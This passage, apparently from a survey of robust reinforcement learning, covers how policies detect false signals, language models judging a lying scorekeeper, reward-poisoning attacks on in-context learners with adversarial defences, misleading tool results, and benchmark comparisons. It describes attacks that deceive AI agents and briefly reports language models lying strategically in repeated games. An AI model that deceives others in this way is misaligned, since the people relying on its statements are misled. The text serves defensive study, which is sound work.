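These levels are unfamiliar, but the policy's observations of them are accurate. A policy that succeeds on a new racing track can handle new bends, but it may still miss a false signpost. A level generator could add false signposts, but the designer would have to decide how often they appear, and the CoinRun and maze experiments suggest that the right frequency depends on the game.

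## Policies that use past play to detect false signals

A policy with a memory could detect a false signal and allow for it the next time, as long as something later in the game conflicts with the signal. For example, a false signpost on a racing track looks the same as a true one, but a driver who sees the road bend the other way learns that the sign is wrong and can allow for it on the next lap.

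A player can detect false signals when two clues conflict, as in Fibble, or when a clue conflicts with its outcome. For example, suppose someone may have wired the loudspeakers in the tiger game in reverse. Growls come from the tiger's side 90% of the time if the wiring is normal and 10% of the time if it is reversed. Two growls in the same round agree 82% of the time in both cases, so listening alone can't reveal the wiring. The player can learn about it by opening a door and comparing the growls with where the tiger was. The wiring stays the same when the game resets, so the player can use this knowledge in the next round.

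### Updating trust in a source

The same belief update that tracks the tiger can track the reliability of a source. Let $U$ be the possibility that the source is right 10% of the time and $R$ the possibility that it is right 90% of the time. Each error that the player has checked is nine times as likely under $U$ as under $R$, and each correct answer is nine times as likely under $R$. After $e$ errors and $k$ correct answers, the odds are

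$$\frac{\Pr(U \mid \text{record})}{\Pr(R \mid \text{record})} = \frac{\Pr(U)}{\Pr(R)} \times 9^{\,e-k}$$

The table starts from equal odds and assumes that every checked answer was wrong.

| Checked errors | Odds that the source is unreliable | Chance that its next answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 81 to 1 | 89% |
| 3 | 729 to 1 | 90% |

After two errors, a player who reverses the next yes/no answer will be right 89% of the time. A single correct answer would bring the odds back down to 9 to 1.

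The result depends on which possibilities the player considers. Suppose the source might also be guessing at random, and all three possibilities start out equally likely. After two errors, there is still a 23% chance that it is guessing, so reversing its next answer gives the right answer only 80% of the time.

### A lying scorekeeper or a changed game

The update works only if the player can check outcomes independently. Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, tested language models in a game where the source under suspicion also reports the outcomes. The player chooses between two options, one of which is worth a point, and a scorekeeper reports the result. The reports are accurate for the first four rounds. After that, the options may swap values, the scorekeeper may start reversing every result it reports, or both or neither may happen.

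If the reports flip after round 4, either the options have swapped or the scorekeeper is lying. Both explanations predict the same reports in every later round, as in Everitt and colleagues' mirror games, so further play can't distinguish them. One independently verified record of the actual reward in any round after the flip can, because a scorekeeper that starts lying never stops.

Nik Khah gave such a record to three models from 2024 and asked whether the scorekeeper was honest. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. The table shows how often they were right.

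| What happened after round 4 | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 84% | 62% | 74% |
| The options swapped values | 76% | 42% | 52% |
| The scorekeeper lied | 93% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Both | 94% | 100% | 99.6% |

The models caught nearly every lying scorekeeper but often accused honest ones. Irrelevant details affected how often they did this. The Qwen models made more false accusations when the record covered round 6 instead of round 5, and Llama made more when the letter for "honest" came later among the possible answer letters. The models understood the task well enough to be right at least 96% of the time when told outright that nothing had changed. The results for swapped options are weaker evidence because Llama was right only 74% of the time there, even with the answer in the prompt.

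Even when the models spotted a lying scorekeeper, they usually failed to use its reports correctly. In a separate prompt, Nik Khah also asked them which of two new options won, with only the scorekeeper's reports as evidence. A player who knows that every report is reversed should pick the option reported as losing. In games where they had correctly identified the liar, the Qwen models did this 12% to 20% of the time and Llama 37% to 44%. Models that can reason before answering might do much better at both questions, but the experiment doesn't test this.

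### How a network can learn to update

A recurrent network, such as the LSTM in the ATLA experiments, updates its memory $h_t$ at each step using the latest observation and the previous action and reward, then chooses an action:

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1}, o_t, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

This formula has no term for reliability, but training can shape $f_\theta$ so that $h_t$ keeps track of a source's errors if remembering them leads to higher rewards. *What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) concludes from experiments that the memory of such agents acts as a belief state, much like the running probabilities above. However, the paper also mentions an agent with memory that did about as well as a random policy on the Alchemy benchmark when it wasn't told during training which task it was playing.

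A policy often needs more than one episode to learn about a source. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes the usual solution, in which several episodes share a hidden context. The game resets after each episode, but the context and the network's memory carry over. For deception, the context could be how often the source lies. Training across many contexts teaches the network how to learn about new ones, which is why the method is called meta-reinforcement learning.

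The reward has to cover all the linked episodes. Suppose a policy plays several rounds of the one-move game (10 or −20 for trusting the cue, 1 for playing safe) with a source that is equally likely to be always honest or always lying. Trusting the cue scores −5 on average in a single round, so a policy rewarded for each round separately should play safe. But playing safe gives the same reward whether or not the cue was true, so the policy learns nothing about the source and faces the same choice in the next round.

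Over $n$ rounds, the policy could instead trust the cue once and then continue only if it was true. The average total is

$$-5 + (n-1)\,\frac{10+1}{2} = -5 + 5.5(n-1)$$

Playing safe in all $n$ rounds earns $n$. With two rounds, making the test earns 0.5, less than the 2 from playing safe. With three rounds the test earns 6 compared with 3, and with ten it earns 44.5 compared with 10. A policy trained to maximize the reward of one round at a time would never learn to make this test.

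Training also has to include sources that give false signals. Otherwise it doesn't reward the policy for keeping track of errors, as with the robots trained on clean signals in the ATLA experiments.

### Adapting from the transcript

A language model can use the transcript of a game as its memory, because each move it makes depends on all the text so far. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* describes PAPRIKA, a 2025 method for improving this ability by training on many kinds of game. There are ten:

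- Twenty questions, guessing a city, Wordle and Mastermind
- Battleship and Minesweeper
- A murder mystery and customer-service conversations
- Puzzles about the rule behind a changing row of cells
- A bandit, in which the player tries several options with random rewards and then names the best one

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, played most of the training tasks 20 times each. The researchers first trained it to imitate successful games. They then used pairs of games from the same task to train it to favour the moves from the quickest win over those from a failure or a much slower win. The training data contained about 22,500 games. On new tasks of the same ten kinds, the average success rate rose by 47% of its original value.

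The researchers also left one kind of game at a time out of training and tested the model on it. After training on the other nine kinds, the model's success rate on the bandit rose from 42.25% to 62.25%. Its performance on Mastermind hardly improved. The bandit result comes from a single test task, so it may not hold for bandits in general.

In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models across linked episodes with a method called ORBIT. The model gets three attempts at the same task and is given the full transcript of its earlier attempts. Its reward is the number of attempts that succeed, so a failed first attempt can still lead to a higher reward if it reveals something useful. The training games were Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, blackjack, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a bias to discover.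 The test games, Mastermind and a maze with a hidden map, did not appear in training.

The table shows Qwen3-8B's success rate on the third attempt before training, after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same games with a reward for single attempts, and after ORBIT.

| Model | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22% | 27% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

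Ordinary training helped a lot in the maze but not in Mastermind. Its success rates levelled off or fell over the three attempts, while ORBIT's rose in both games. Lin and colleagues report that a larger, 14-billion-parameter model matched GPT-5.2's average over the two games after the same training.

The ORBIT model may make better use of what it finds while exploring. After a failed first attempt, it visited 4.7 new positions on the second, compared with 4.1 after ordinary training and 1.6 before training, so its advantage doesn't seem to come mainly from exploring more.

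Neither study describes a test game with deliberately false feedback. PAPRIKA's bandit has noisy rewards, and the language model that answers the player's questions in four PAPRIKA games might make mistakes, but neither is meant to mislead the player. The results therefore show that models can learn to adapt to unfamiliar rules, but don't show whether they can resist deception. Some of the habits they learn could even hurt their performance when feedback is false. In one maze, the ORBIT model avoided a route because it had failed there before. If the game had falsely reported a wall on the correct route, the same habit would have led the model away from the goal.

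### Recovering from poisoned rewards

Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025) tested resistance to deception directly in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*. They used the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), a small network that reads a record of past actions and rewards and predicts the best next action. It trains on many tasks in which the best action is known, then plays new tasks with its weights frozen. Because it still relies on the rewards it reads, false rewards can mislead it even after training.

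Most of the tests used a bandit with five arms (options), each with an average reward between 0 and 1. The agent chooses an arm 500 times. An attacker falsifies 40% of the rewards, picked at random, by adding a fixed amount $\phi_i$ to the reward from arm $i$. If the arm's true average is $\mu_i$, the average that the agent observes is

$$\mu_i + 0.4\,\phi_i$$

Suppose the best arm averages 0.9 and the next best 0.6. The attacker subtracts 2 from about 40% of the best arm's rewards, which lowers its observed average to about 0.1, so an agent that compares averages will choose the other arm. The record still contains evidence of the attack, because about 60% of the best arm's rewards cluster around 0.9 and the rest around −1.1, which is far below any arm's possible average.

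To teach the network to use such evidence, Sasnauskas and colleagues gave each of 200 training tasks its own attacker and repeated three steps for 20 rounds:

1. Let the network play while the attackers falsify its rewards.
2. Update each attacker to lower the network's true reward, with a penalty for changing rewards by more than a set budget.
3. Update the network to predict the truly best action from the falsified record.

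They tested the result, which they call AT-DPT, against attackers from other training runs and compared it with the ordinary DPT and two hand-designed algorithms. One, Thompson sampling, is a standard method that picks each arm as often as it seems likely to be the best. The other, crUCB, ignores each arm's highest and lowest rewards to guard against false ones. The table shows regret, which here means the true reward lost over 500 choices compared with always choosing the best arm. Choosing at random would lose about 167.

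| Algorithm | Attack trained against AT-DPT | Attack trained against DPT | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | 63.6 | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| AT-DPT | 24.2 | 24.8 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 106.3 | 97.7 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| crUCB | 86.0 | 85.0 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

Adversarial training cut the regret under a trained attack by about 60% and barely reduced performance when the rewards were honest. It gave no protection against the random attack, which adds a randomly chosen amount to each arm's falsified rewards. The network seems to have learned more about typical harmful attacks than about false rewards in general, but it coped with stronger attacks of the same kind. After training against an attacker with a budget of 1, its regret against an attacker with a budget of 3 was 28.5, compared with 63.5 for the ordinary DPT.

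Sasnauskas and colleagues also trained a version on random attacks, which is a form of variant training. When an attacker trained against Thompson sampling falsified 10% of rewards, regret was 22.1 for the ordinary DPT, 17.4 after training on random attacks and 14.4 after adversarial training.

An attacker that can see the agent's history is more dangerous. Against such an attacker, AT-DPT's regret was 88, not clearly better than the ordinary DPT's 98, given margins of error of about 20. Training AT-DPT against attackers of this kind reduced its regret to 37. This training also appeared to raise its regret without an attack from 14 to 21, but that estimate is uncertain too.

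The protection lowered scores without an attack by more in a grid game with two hidden goals, one worth twice as much as the other. Against an attack trained on the ordinary DPT, AT-DPT averaged 268 points and the ordinary DPT 144. Without an attack, AT-DPT earned 267 and the ordinary DPT 307.

A designer who doesn't know the best action in every training task also couldn't easily train such a network. When the second-best arm replaced the best one in 30% of the bandit's training examples, AT-DPT's regret against the attack trained on it rose from 24 to 41, which is still lower than the ordinary DPT's.

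### Where the inference breaks down

Past play can't help a policy detect false signals if nothing ever checks the source. False answers can also steer a policy away from the checks that exist. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compares agents that use software tools under accurate results, misleading results and no results. It examines cases where misleading results are worse for the agent than no results, and finds that the main risk is false feedback that keeps sending the agent in the wrong direction. An agent that uses a false result to choose its next search may never reach the page that would correct the error.

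Even a player that can check the feedback may have too few turns to tell whether it is reliable. Two errors were enough in the example above because the two kinds of source were so different. If the source is right either 60% or 40% of the time, each error multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and it takes 11 errors in a row to reach 81 to 1. ORBIT's version of Mastermind allows three attempts of three guesses each, so a player could hardly use many of its nine guesses to test the feedback.

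A source can also build trust before it starts lying. Suppose it is right ten times in a row, and the policy uses the update above, which assumes that reliability never changes. The odds are then 3.5 billion to 1 in the source's favour. If the source now lies every time, the policy keeps trusting it for ten rounds and loses 200 points, after earning 100 from the honest answers.

The policy can protect itself by assuming that a source may change. If it allows a 1% chance in each round that a reliable source becomes unreliable or the reverse, its odds that the source is reliable level off at about 88 to 1. After two lies the odds are roughly even, so it stops following the cue and loses only 40 points. But a reliable source is wrong 10% of the time, so it will occasionally make two errors in a row, and the policy will stop following it even though it is still reliable.

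Nik Khah's scorekeeper also stops being honest after four rounds, but the rules warn the player that this may happen, and the scorekeeper doesn't choose when. An attacker that sees the agent's history could learn to behave honestly at first. Sasnauskas and colleagues don't report whether their attacker did.

A strategic liar might need to lie only once. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), language models play repeated games in which they announce their moves before making them. Before each round, a model sees the trust scores it gave the other players, such as 2 out of 5 for one who announced a cheap option and then chose an expensive one. These scores can expose a habitual liar, but a player who keeps every promise until the most valuable round would enter that round with a high score. A policy can't predict a player's first lie from past play, so it can only limit how much it risks on one source,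 and it gives up some reward whenever that source is honest.

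## Direct comparisons of the training methods

Most of the experiments so far compared one remedy with clean training, and each used its own tasks, budget and kind of error. A gain of 2,000 points on a walking robot is therefore hard to compare with a gain of six percentage points on tool calls. Finding out which training works better requires training policies with several methods on the same tasks and testing the frozen policies on the same disturbances. Four studies do something like this, though none tests clues that are false by design, as Fibble's are.

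### Twenty methods on the same tests

RobustRLlib, the 2026 benchmark from Chen and colleagues, covers the most methods, with six standard algorithms and 14 robust ones in its main comparison. Some learn online, by playing, and others learn offline, from a fixed record of about a million steps of earlier play. The tasks include walking robots, a robot arm, mazes, a racing car and a lunar lander.

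Returns on these tasks have very different scales, so the benchmark converts each average return $R$ into a score:

$$S = 100\,\frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

On the walking robots, a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. For Hopper, these scores correspond to returns of −20 and 3,234, so a return of 2,000 scores 62.

The 220 disturbed settings each change one property of a task, at one of four levels of severity. For the walking robots, the mildest level changes gravity, the body or the strength of the motors by 10%, and the most severe by 40%. Robust methods averaged 10.3 points more than standard ones at the mildest level and 5.1 points more at the most severe. Scores fell in both groups as the disturbances grew, but the robust group lost about five points more between those two levels.

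Some of the lead also comes from better starting algorithms. The table shows each group's lead over the average of all six standard algorithms, then its lead when Chen and colleagues compared each method with the algorithm it builds on.

| Group of robust methods | Lead over all standard algorithms | Lead over own starting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| Online, disturbed simulator | 9.6 | 6.6 |
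| Offline, changed learning rule | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Offline, altered data | 7.6 | −0.1 |
| Offline, learned model of the task | 9.8 | 2.5 |

The gains of both online groups are probably real, since their 95% confidence intervals (2.8 to 8.3 and 3.8 to 9.6) exclude zero. But the intervals overlap so much that neither group is clearly better. The groups also don't separate variant training from adversarial training, because the group with disturbed simulators contains both domain randomization and RARL, in which an adversary pushes the robot.

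Offline methods gained less over their starting algorithms. Chen and colleagues suggest that a fixed record of past play may contain too few of the conditions that appear in the tests.

### Leaders for different kinds of error

A second set of tests used only Hopper and applied each kind of disturbance separately. The table shows which online method did best against each. ATLA-SA is the version of ATLA with memory and the smoothness penalty, and DR-SAC is domain randomization with SAC.

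| Disturbance | Examples | Best online method |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Random sensor noise, errors chosen to change the action | ATLA-SA |
| Actions | Random noise, a constant offset, a change that opposes the chosen action | ATLA-SA |
| Physics | Weaker motors, occasional pushes | DR-SAC |
| Delay | Observations up to 16 milliseconds late, actions one step late | DR-SAC |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's intended target doesn't reliably predict its strengths. ATLA-SA, which targets errors in observations, came first for both observations and actions. DR-SAC, which targets physics, came first for both physics and delay. RARL also targets physics but didn't come first in any category. The target therefore seems to be a partial guide among online methods. The leading offline methods varied more.

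Even the strongest methods performed badly under several disturbances at once. Chen and colleagues tested ATLA-SA and the best offline method on Hopper, combining altered friction, masses and motors, occasional pushes, noisy actions and delays in the same episode. They also tested both methods on a robot arm that pushes an object. Both methods fell below half of their undisturbed scores. Delay alone reduced the Hopper score by about two-thirds, because a balancing robot falls over if it reacts late.

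### Why the comparison is unequal

RobustRLlib's domain randomization varied physics but kept observations accurate. On the walking robots, it drew gravity, body and motor strength from 90% to 110% of normal. ATLA-SA had trained on false sensor readings, so its lead on them is unsurprising. No policy in the comparison trained on random observation errors, so the result doesn't show that adversarial errors are better training than random ones.

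The main comparison favors domain randomization in a similar way. Of its 220 settings, 212 change the physics, eight interfere with the agent's actions, and none falsifies an observation. For the walking robots, the policies trained with domain randomization had practiced with variations in the same three properties that the tests changed, and the training range matched the mildest test level.

The two leaders differed in other ways too:

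| | ATLA-SA | DR-SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Starting algorithm | PPO | SAC |
| Steps of play | About 5 million | 1 million |
| Memory | Last 100 steps | None |
| Errors in training | Observations, chosen by an adversary | Physics, drawn at random |

The difference in steps overstates the difference in computation, because SAC does more work per step. On Walker2d, two million steps of PPO took 0.8 hours on a graphics processor, while one million steps of SAC took 1.6 hours. Chen and colleagues kept ATLA's original training budget. But ATLA also trained for about two and a half times as many steps as the plain PPO policy it was compared with, so part of its lead over PPO may come from longer training.

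The attack on observations may also have been weaker against ATLA-SA than against the other policies. According to the benchmark's appendix, the attack needs a policy without memory, but ATLA-SA's policy has memory. It isn't clear how Chen and colleagues adapted the attack.

A fair test would train two policies with the same algorithm with memory, the same set of permitted false observations and the same amount of play. Errors would be drawn at random for one policy and chosen by an adversary for the other. Researchers would then test both on random errors, fixed lies and newly trained attackers. In Fibble, the two training runs would differ only in whether chance or an adversary picks the false tile.

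Chen and colleagues came closer to equal conditions on a simulated humanoid and on a robot arm that opens a drawer. All five methods started from PPO and used the same total number of steps, around 150 million per task. On the humanoid, domain randomization also included noisy observations. But ATLA's training also randomized physics, so the comparison still doesn't isolate the adversary's effect. The tests also changed physics and delays rather than observations.

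The drawer task also shows that a policy with a high success rate can be unsafe. Under unfamiliar physics, the policy trained with domain randomization opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes but exceeded a safety limit on its joints in every episode. SPiDR, which also penalizes uncertain safety outcomes, had the same success rate and stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes.

In a final test, Chen and colleagues disturbed a policy that controls two robot arms from camera images. The policy kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity, but only 33% under the strongest blur. A change in brightness altered the images about seven times as much as the blur did but had almost no effect on performance, so the size of a disturbance was a poor guide to its harm.

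### Slight changes that no adversary chose

In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, an older study, Korkmaz (2023) found a similar problem in Atari games by changing whole screens in simple ways, such as tilting them by a few degrees or moving them by a pixel or two. These changes were the same for every policy and required no knowledge of the policies' weights.

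Korkmaz measured the harm as an impact:

$$I = \frac{\text{clean score} - \text{disturbed score}}{\text{clean score} - \text{lowest possible score}}$$

An impact of 0 means no harm, and 1 means the policy got the lowest possible score. The clean-trained policies used Double DQN, a refinement of DQN. Korkmaz averaged the results over ten runs.

Small changes to the screen badly hurt these policies. In BankHeist, tilting the screen by 1.4 degrees cut the average score to 2 points, while a strong attack with full access to the policy cut it to 15. In Pong, a slight blur made the policy lose every point. In JamesBond, moving the screen by one pixel had an impact of 0.87, compared with 0.45 for the attack.

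A tilted screen still shows nearly everything the policy needs, but the policy's way of interpreting it no longer works. The rerouted growl in the tiger game causes the same problem.

Korkmaz then tested two kinds of adversarially trained policy. One used the smoothness penalty from Zhang and colleagues (2020). The other used RADIAL, a 2021 method that calculates how far small pixel changes could move the network's estimates and penalizes any overlap that could make a worse action look better. The table shows the impact on each policy.

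| Game and disturbance | Clean training | Smoothness penalty | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist, brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| BankHeist, compression | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| BankHeist, blur | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| BankHeist, rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| BankHeist, shift | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pong, brightness and contrast | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pong, compression | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
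| Pong, blur | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Pong, rotation | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pong, shift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Nearly every policy collapsed, so most of the differences are tiny. Korkmaz had used the same perturbation strengths to break the clean-trained policies, and once a policy has the lowest possible score, any further weakness can't lower it. The only large difference favors adversarial training. In BankHeist, blur had almost no effect on the policy trained with the smoothness penalty.

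Korkmaz's claim that adversarial training makes policies less robust depends mainly on another experiment, which varied the strength of brightness, contrast, rotation and compression changes. Clean-trained policies did better over a wide range of strengths. For example, adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel made an adversarially trained policy's performance collapse but barely affected a clean-trained one.

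This doesn't contradict the proofs for the smoothness penalty, which covered changes of up to one brightness level per pixel. If Korkmaz's numbers are in ordinary brightness levels, as their range suggests, the smallest of these changes was about three times that limit, so the proofs don't apply. But it is surprising that the adversarially trained policy did worse than one with no protection.

Korkmaz's explanation is that attacks tend to add fine detail that changes from pixel to pixel, while a brightness change affects broad areas. Training against attacks may therefore leave a policy more sensitive to broad changes. The blur result in BankHeist fits this, because blur removes fine detail and the policy with the smoothness penalty did almost as well without it. But RADIAL's policy collapsed under the same blur, and all three policies failed under compression, which also removes fine detail.

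The evidence is also narrow because the table covers only two games and two defences, which date from 2020 and 2021. Neither defence trains a separate adversary, as ATLA does, or gives the policy a memory. In RobustRLlib, ATLA-SA did best on a mixture of random noise and chosen errors in Hopper's sensors, which suggests that the harm isn't universal. However, small sensor noise is much closer to ATLA-SA's training than a brighter screen is to training on single brightness levels.

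Korkmaz also didn't compare these policies with one trained on tilted, blurred or brightened screens. Such variant training is the obvious remedy for a designer who expects those changes. The study is therefore good evidence that protection against one set of errors may not extend to another, but weak evidence for preferring clean training.

### Random pushes and chosen pushes

In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) compared random and adversarial disturbances more directly. They used two small tasks in which a cart has to balance either one pole or two poles joined end to end. They trained every method with the same network and learning algorithm, DDPG (similar to SAC but without the bonus for random behaviour), and repeated each training run with 20 random seeds.

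One method, RARL, used an adversary that pushed a pole sideways. Another used random pushes on the same pole. A third, domain randomization, changed the masses of the moving parts. Lee and Lee also introduced a method called CoDRA, which discourages the adversary from simply pushing as hard as it can. Its adversary maximizes a ratio:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_k \gamma^k c_{k+1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_k \gamma^k w_k^2\big]}$$

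Here $c$ is a cost for leaning, drifting and using the motor, and $w$ is the push. Suppose a push of 1 leads to a total cost of 3, and a push of 2 leads to a total cost of 9. RARL's adversary would choose the push of 2. CoDRA's adversary would choose the push of 1, because $3/1^2$ is more than $9/2^2$. The cart's policy is still trained only to lower the cost.

After training, Lee and Lee removed the adversaries and tested the policies with a constant push or with altered masses. The table gives the costs for the single pole (lower is better).

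| Training | No disturbance | Constant push of 6 | Worst change in mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |
| Random pushes | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| RARL | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| CoDRA | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |

Training on random masses gave the best result for altered masses and the worst for a strong push. RARL did about as well as clean training in every column, so the adversary added little on this easy task. Training with random pushes made the policy worse on all three measures.

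The results were very different with two poles, where the episode ends if the poles fall. CoDRA's cost without a disturbance was 0.08, about a thirtieth of the cost after clean training. Training on random masses also gave a lower cost than clean training, so robust training doesn't always lower clean performance. Under a constant push of 4, the poles fell in 8% of episodes with CoDRA, compared with 54% to 100% with RARL, clean training and the other methods in the main comparison. At a push of 6, stronger than any in CoDRA's training, they fell in 78% of its episodes.

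Training on random pushes did surprisingly well with two poles. It led to lower costs than RARL for pushes up to 2 and in eight of the nine combinations of masses, while RARL had the lower cost for pushes of 4 and 6. CoDRA had a lower cost than both at every strength of push. At a push of 2, its cost was 0.62, compared with 2.54 after training on random pushes. Averaged over the altered masses, though, CoDRA's advantage over random pushes was small enough to be due to chance.

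The random pushes differed in strength from the adversary's. Lee and Lee drew them from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, while the adversary could push no harder than 2.5 on the single pole and 5 on the double pole. About 40% of the random pushes exceeded the adversary's limit on the single pole, compared with about 10% on the double pole. This may partly explain why random pushes worked so badly on the single pole, the easier task.

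The random pushes also changed at every step and tended to cancel out, whereas an adversary could keep pushing in one direction, as in the test. Variant training would suit this test better if it drew one random push at the start of each episode and held it throughout.

Lee and Lee's study is evidence about random and adversarial training in general, but not about false observations, because its policies always saw the true position of the cart and poles.

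### Adversarial training on new game levels

Xie and Zhang (2025), in *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 500 levels of each of eight Procgen video games and tested them on the full range of levels. Even the plain PPO agent practised on many generated levels, which is a form of variant training, so the experiment measures what an adversary adds to such training.

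The adversary is a second agent learning the same game. Each agent's network has an encoder, which turns the screen into a list of numbers, and a policy, which uses those numbers to choose an action. The first agent runs its screens through both encoders. If its policy chooses a different action when given the other encoder's numbers, the agent may be relying on irrelevant details, such as the background.

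The first agent's training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \alpha\,\big(D_{\text{own}} - D_{\text{other}}\big)$$

$L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary PPO loss. $D_{\text{own}}$ measures how much swapping the encoders changes the first agent's choices, and $D_{\text{other}}$ measures how much it changes the second agent's. As the first agent lowers the total, the swap changes its own choices less and its partner's more. The agents then exchange roles. Neither agent changes the screen, so this differs from an attack on observations.

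Xie and Zhang also prove that the average return over all levels is at least

$$\text{training return} - \frac{2r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}(1-M)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $M$ is the share of all levels that the training set covers. The experiments used $\gamma = 0.999$, so the deduction can be as large as 2,000 times the largest reward, although no return can be more than 1,000 times as large. With 500 levels out of a practically endless supply, $M$ is close to zero and the bound guarantees nothing. The case for the method depends on its test scores.

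The table compares PPO and the two adversarial agents with DAAC, an earlier method that uses separate networks for choosing actions and estimating returns. Each score is an average over three training runs.

| Game | PPO | DAAC | Adversarial, agent 1 | Adversarial, agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 0.49 | 1.19 | 7.90 | 8.12 |
| BossFight | 6.20 | 4.66 | 7.96 | 7.97 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.16 | 1.85 | 2.77 | 2.73 |
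| Chaser | 2.63 | 1.96 | 4.22 | 4.27 |
| Climber | 3.23 | 3.30 | 4.47 | 4.52 |
| CoinRun | 4.59 | 6.74 | 6.71 | 6.80 |
| Dodgeball | 1.59 | 1.38 | 1.55 | 1.59 |
| FruitBot | 1.04 | −0.86 | 8.03 | 8.05 |
| Average | 2.87 | 2.53 | 5.45 | 5.51 |

The adversarial agents beat PPO in six games, did about the same in Dodgeball and did worse in CaveFlyer. BigFish and FruitBot account for about 70% of the gain in the average.

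These scores are averages over the whole of training, so a method that learns faster gets a higher score even if PPO later catches up. The adversarial method also trains two agents for 50 million steps each, so the pair uses twice as much play as one PPO agent. A comparison with PPO trained on more levels or on altered screens would show whether the adversary is worth the extra play, but Xie and Zhang don't make one.

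The test levels were new, but their signals were accurate. In CoinRun, the coin presumably stayed at the far right, so a higher score doesn't show that the agent had learned to look for the coin.

### The methods side by side

The table combines these comparisons with the earlier experiments. Its rows come from different tests, so gains aren't directly comparable across rows. The clean-performance column compares each method with clean training when nothing is disturbed.

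| Method | What it trains on | Where it does best | Cost to clean performance | Compute cost | Evidence in games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training | Truthful signals | Undisturbed tasks, and slight brightness changes in Atari | None | Lowest | Atari, Procgen and Go |
| Domain randomization | Random physics | Altered physics and short delays | Slight with one pole, none with two | About the same as clean training | Racing with altered physics, and mazes with altered physics or actions |
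| Training on deceptive variants | Signals that are false by design | Misleading tool labels | None measurable for tool labels | About the same, unless another model has to write the variants | A bandit with randomly falsified rewards |
| Smoothness penalty | The small observation errors that change the action most | Tiny pixel changes | Up to 12% in three Atari games, up to half on robots | More computation per update, no extra play | Atari |
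| ATLA with memory and penalty | Observation errors from a learned adversary | False sensor readings and altered actions | Up to 14% on four robots | Extra play for the adversary | Racing with altered physics, and mazes with altered physics or actions |
| RARL | Pushes from a learned adversary | Strong pushes with two poles, compared with random pushes | None with one pole | A second learner and its play | Racing with altered physics, and mazes with altered physics or actions |
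| CoDRA | Pushes from a restrained adversary | Pushes with two poles | Three times the cost with one pole, far lower cost with two | A second learner, but no separate play | None |
| Repeated attack and defence | Opponents trained to beat the latest policy | Attacks already used in training | Probably small, since most training games are still self-play | Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as resisting them | Go |
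| Adversarial training on false rewards | Rewards falsified by trained attackers | Similar attacks on rewards | Slight in a bandit, 13% in a grid game | Many attackers trained alongside the policy | Bandits and a grid game |
| Dual-agent training | Disagreements between two encoders | New levels in six of eight Procgen games | Lower scores in one game | Two agents and twice the play | Procgen, with truthful signals |
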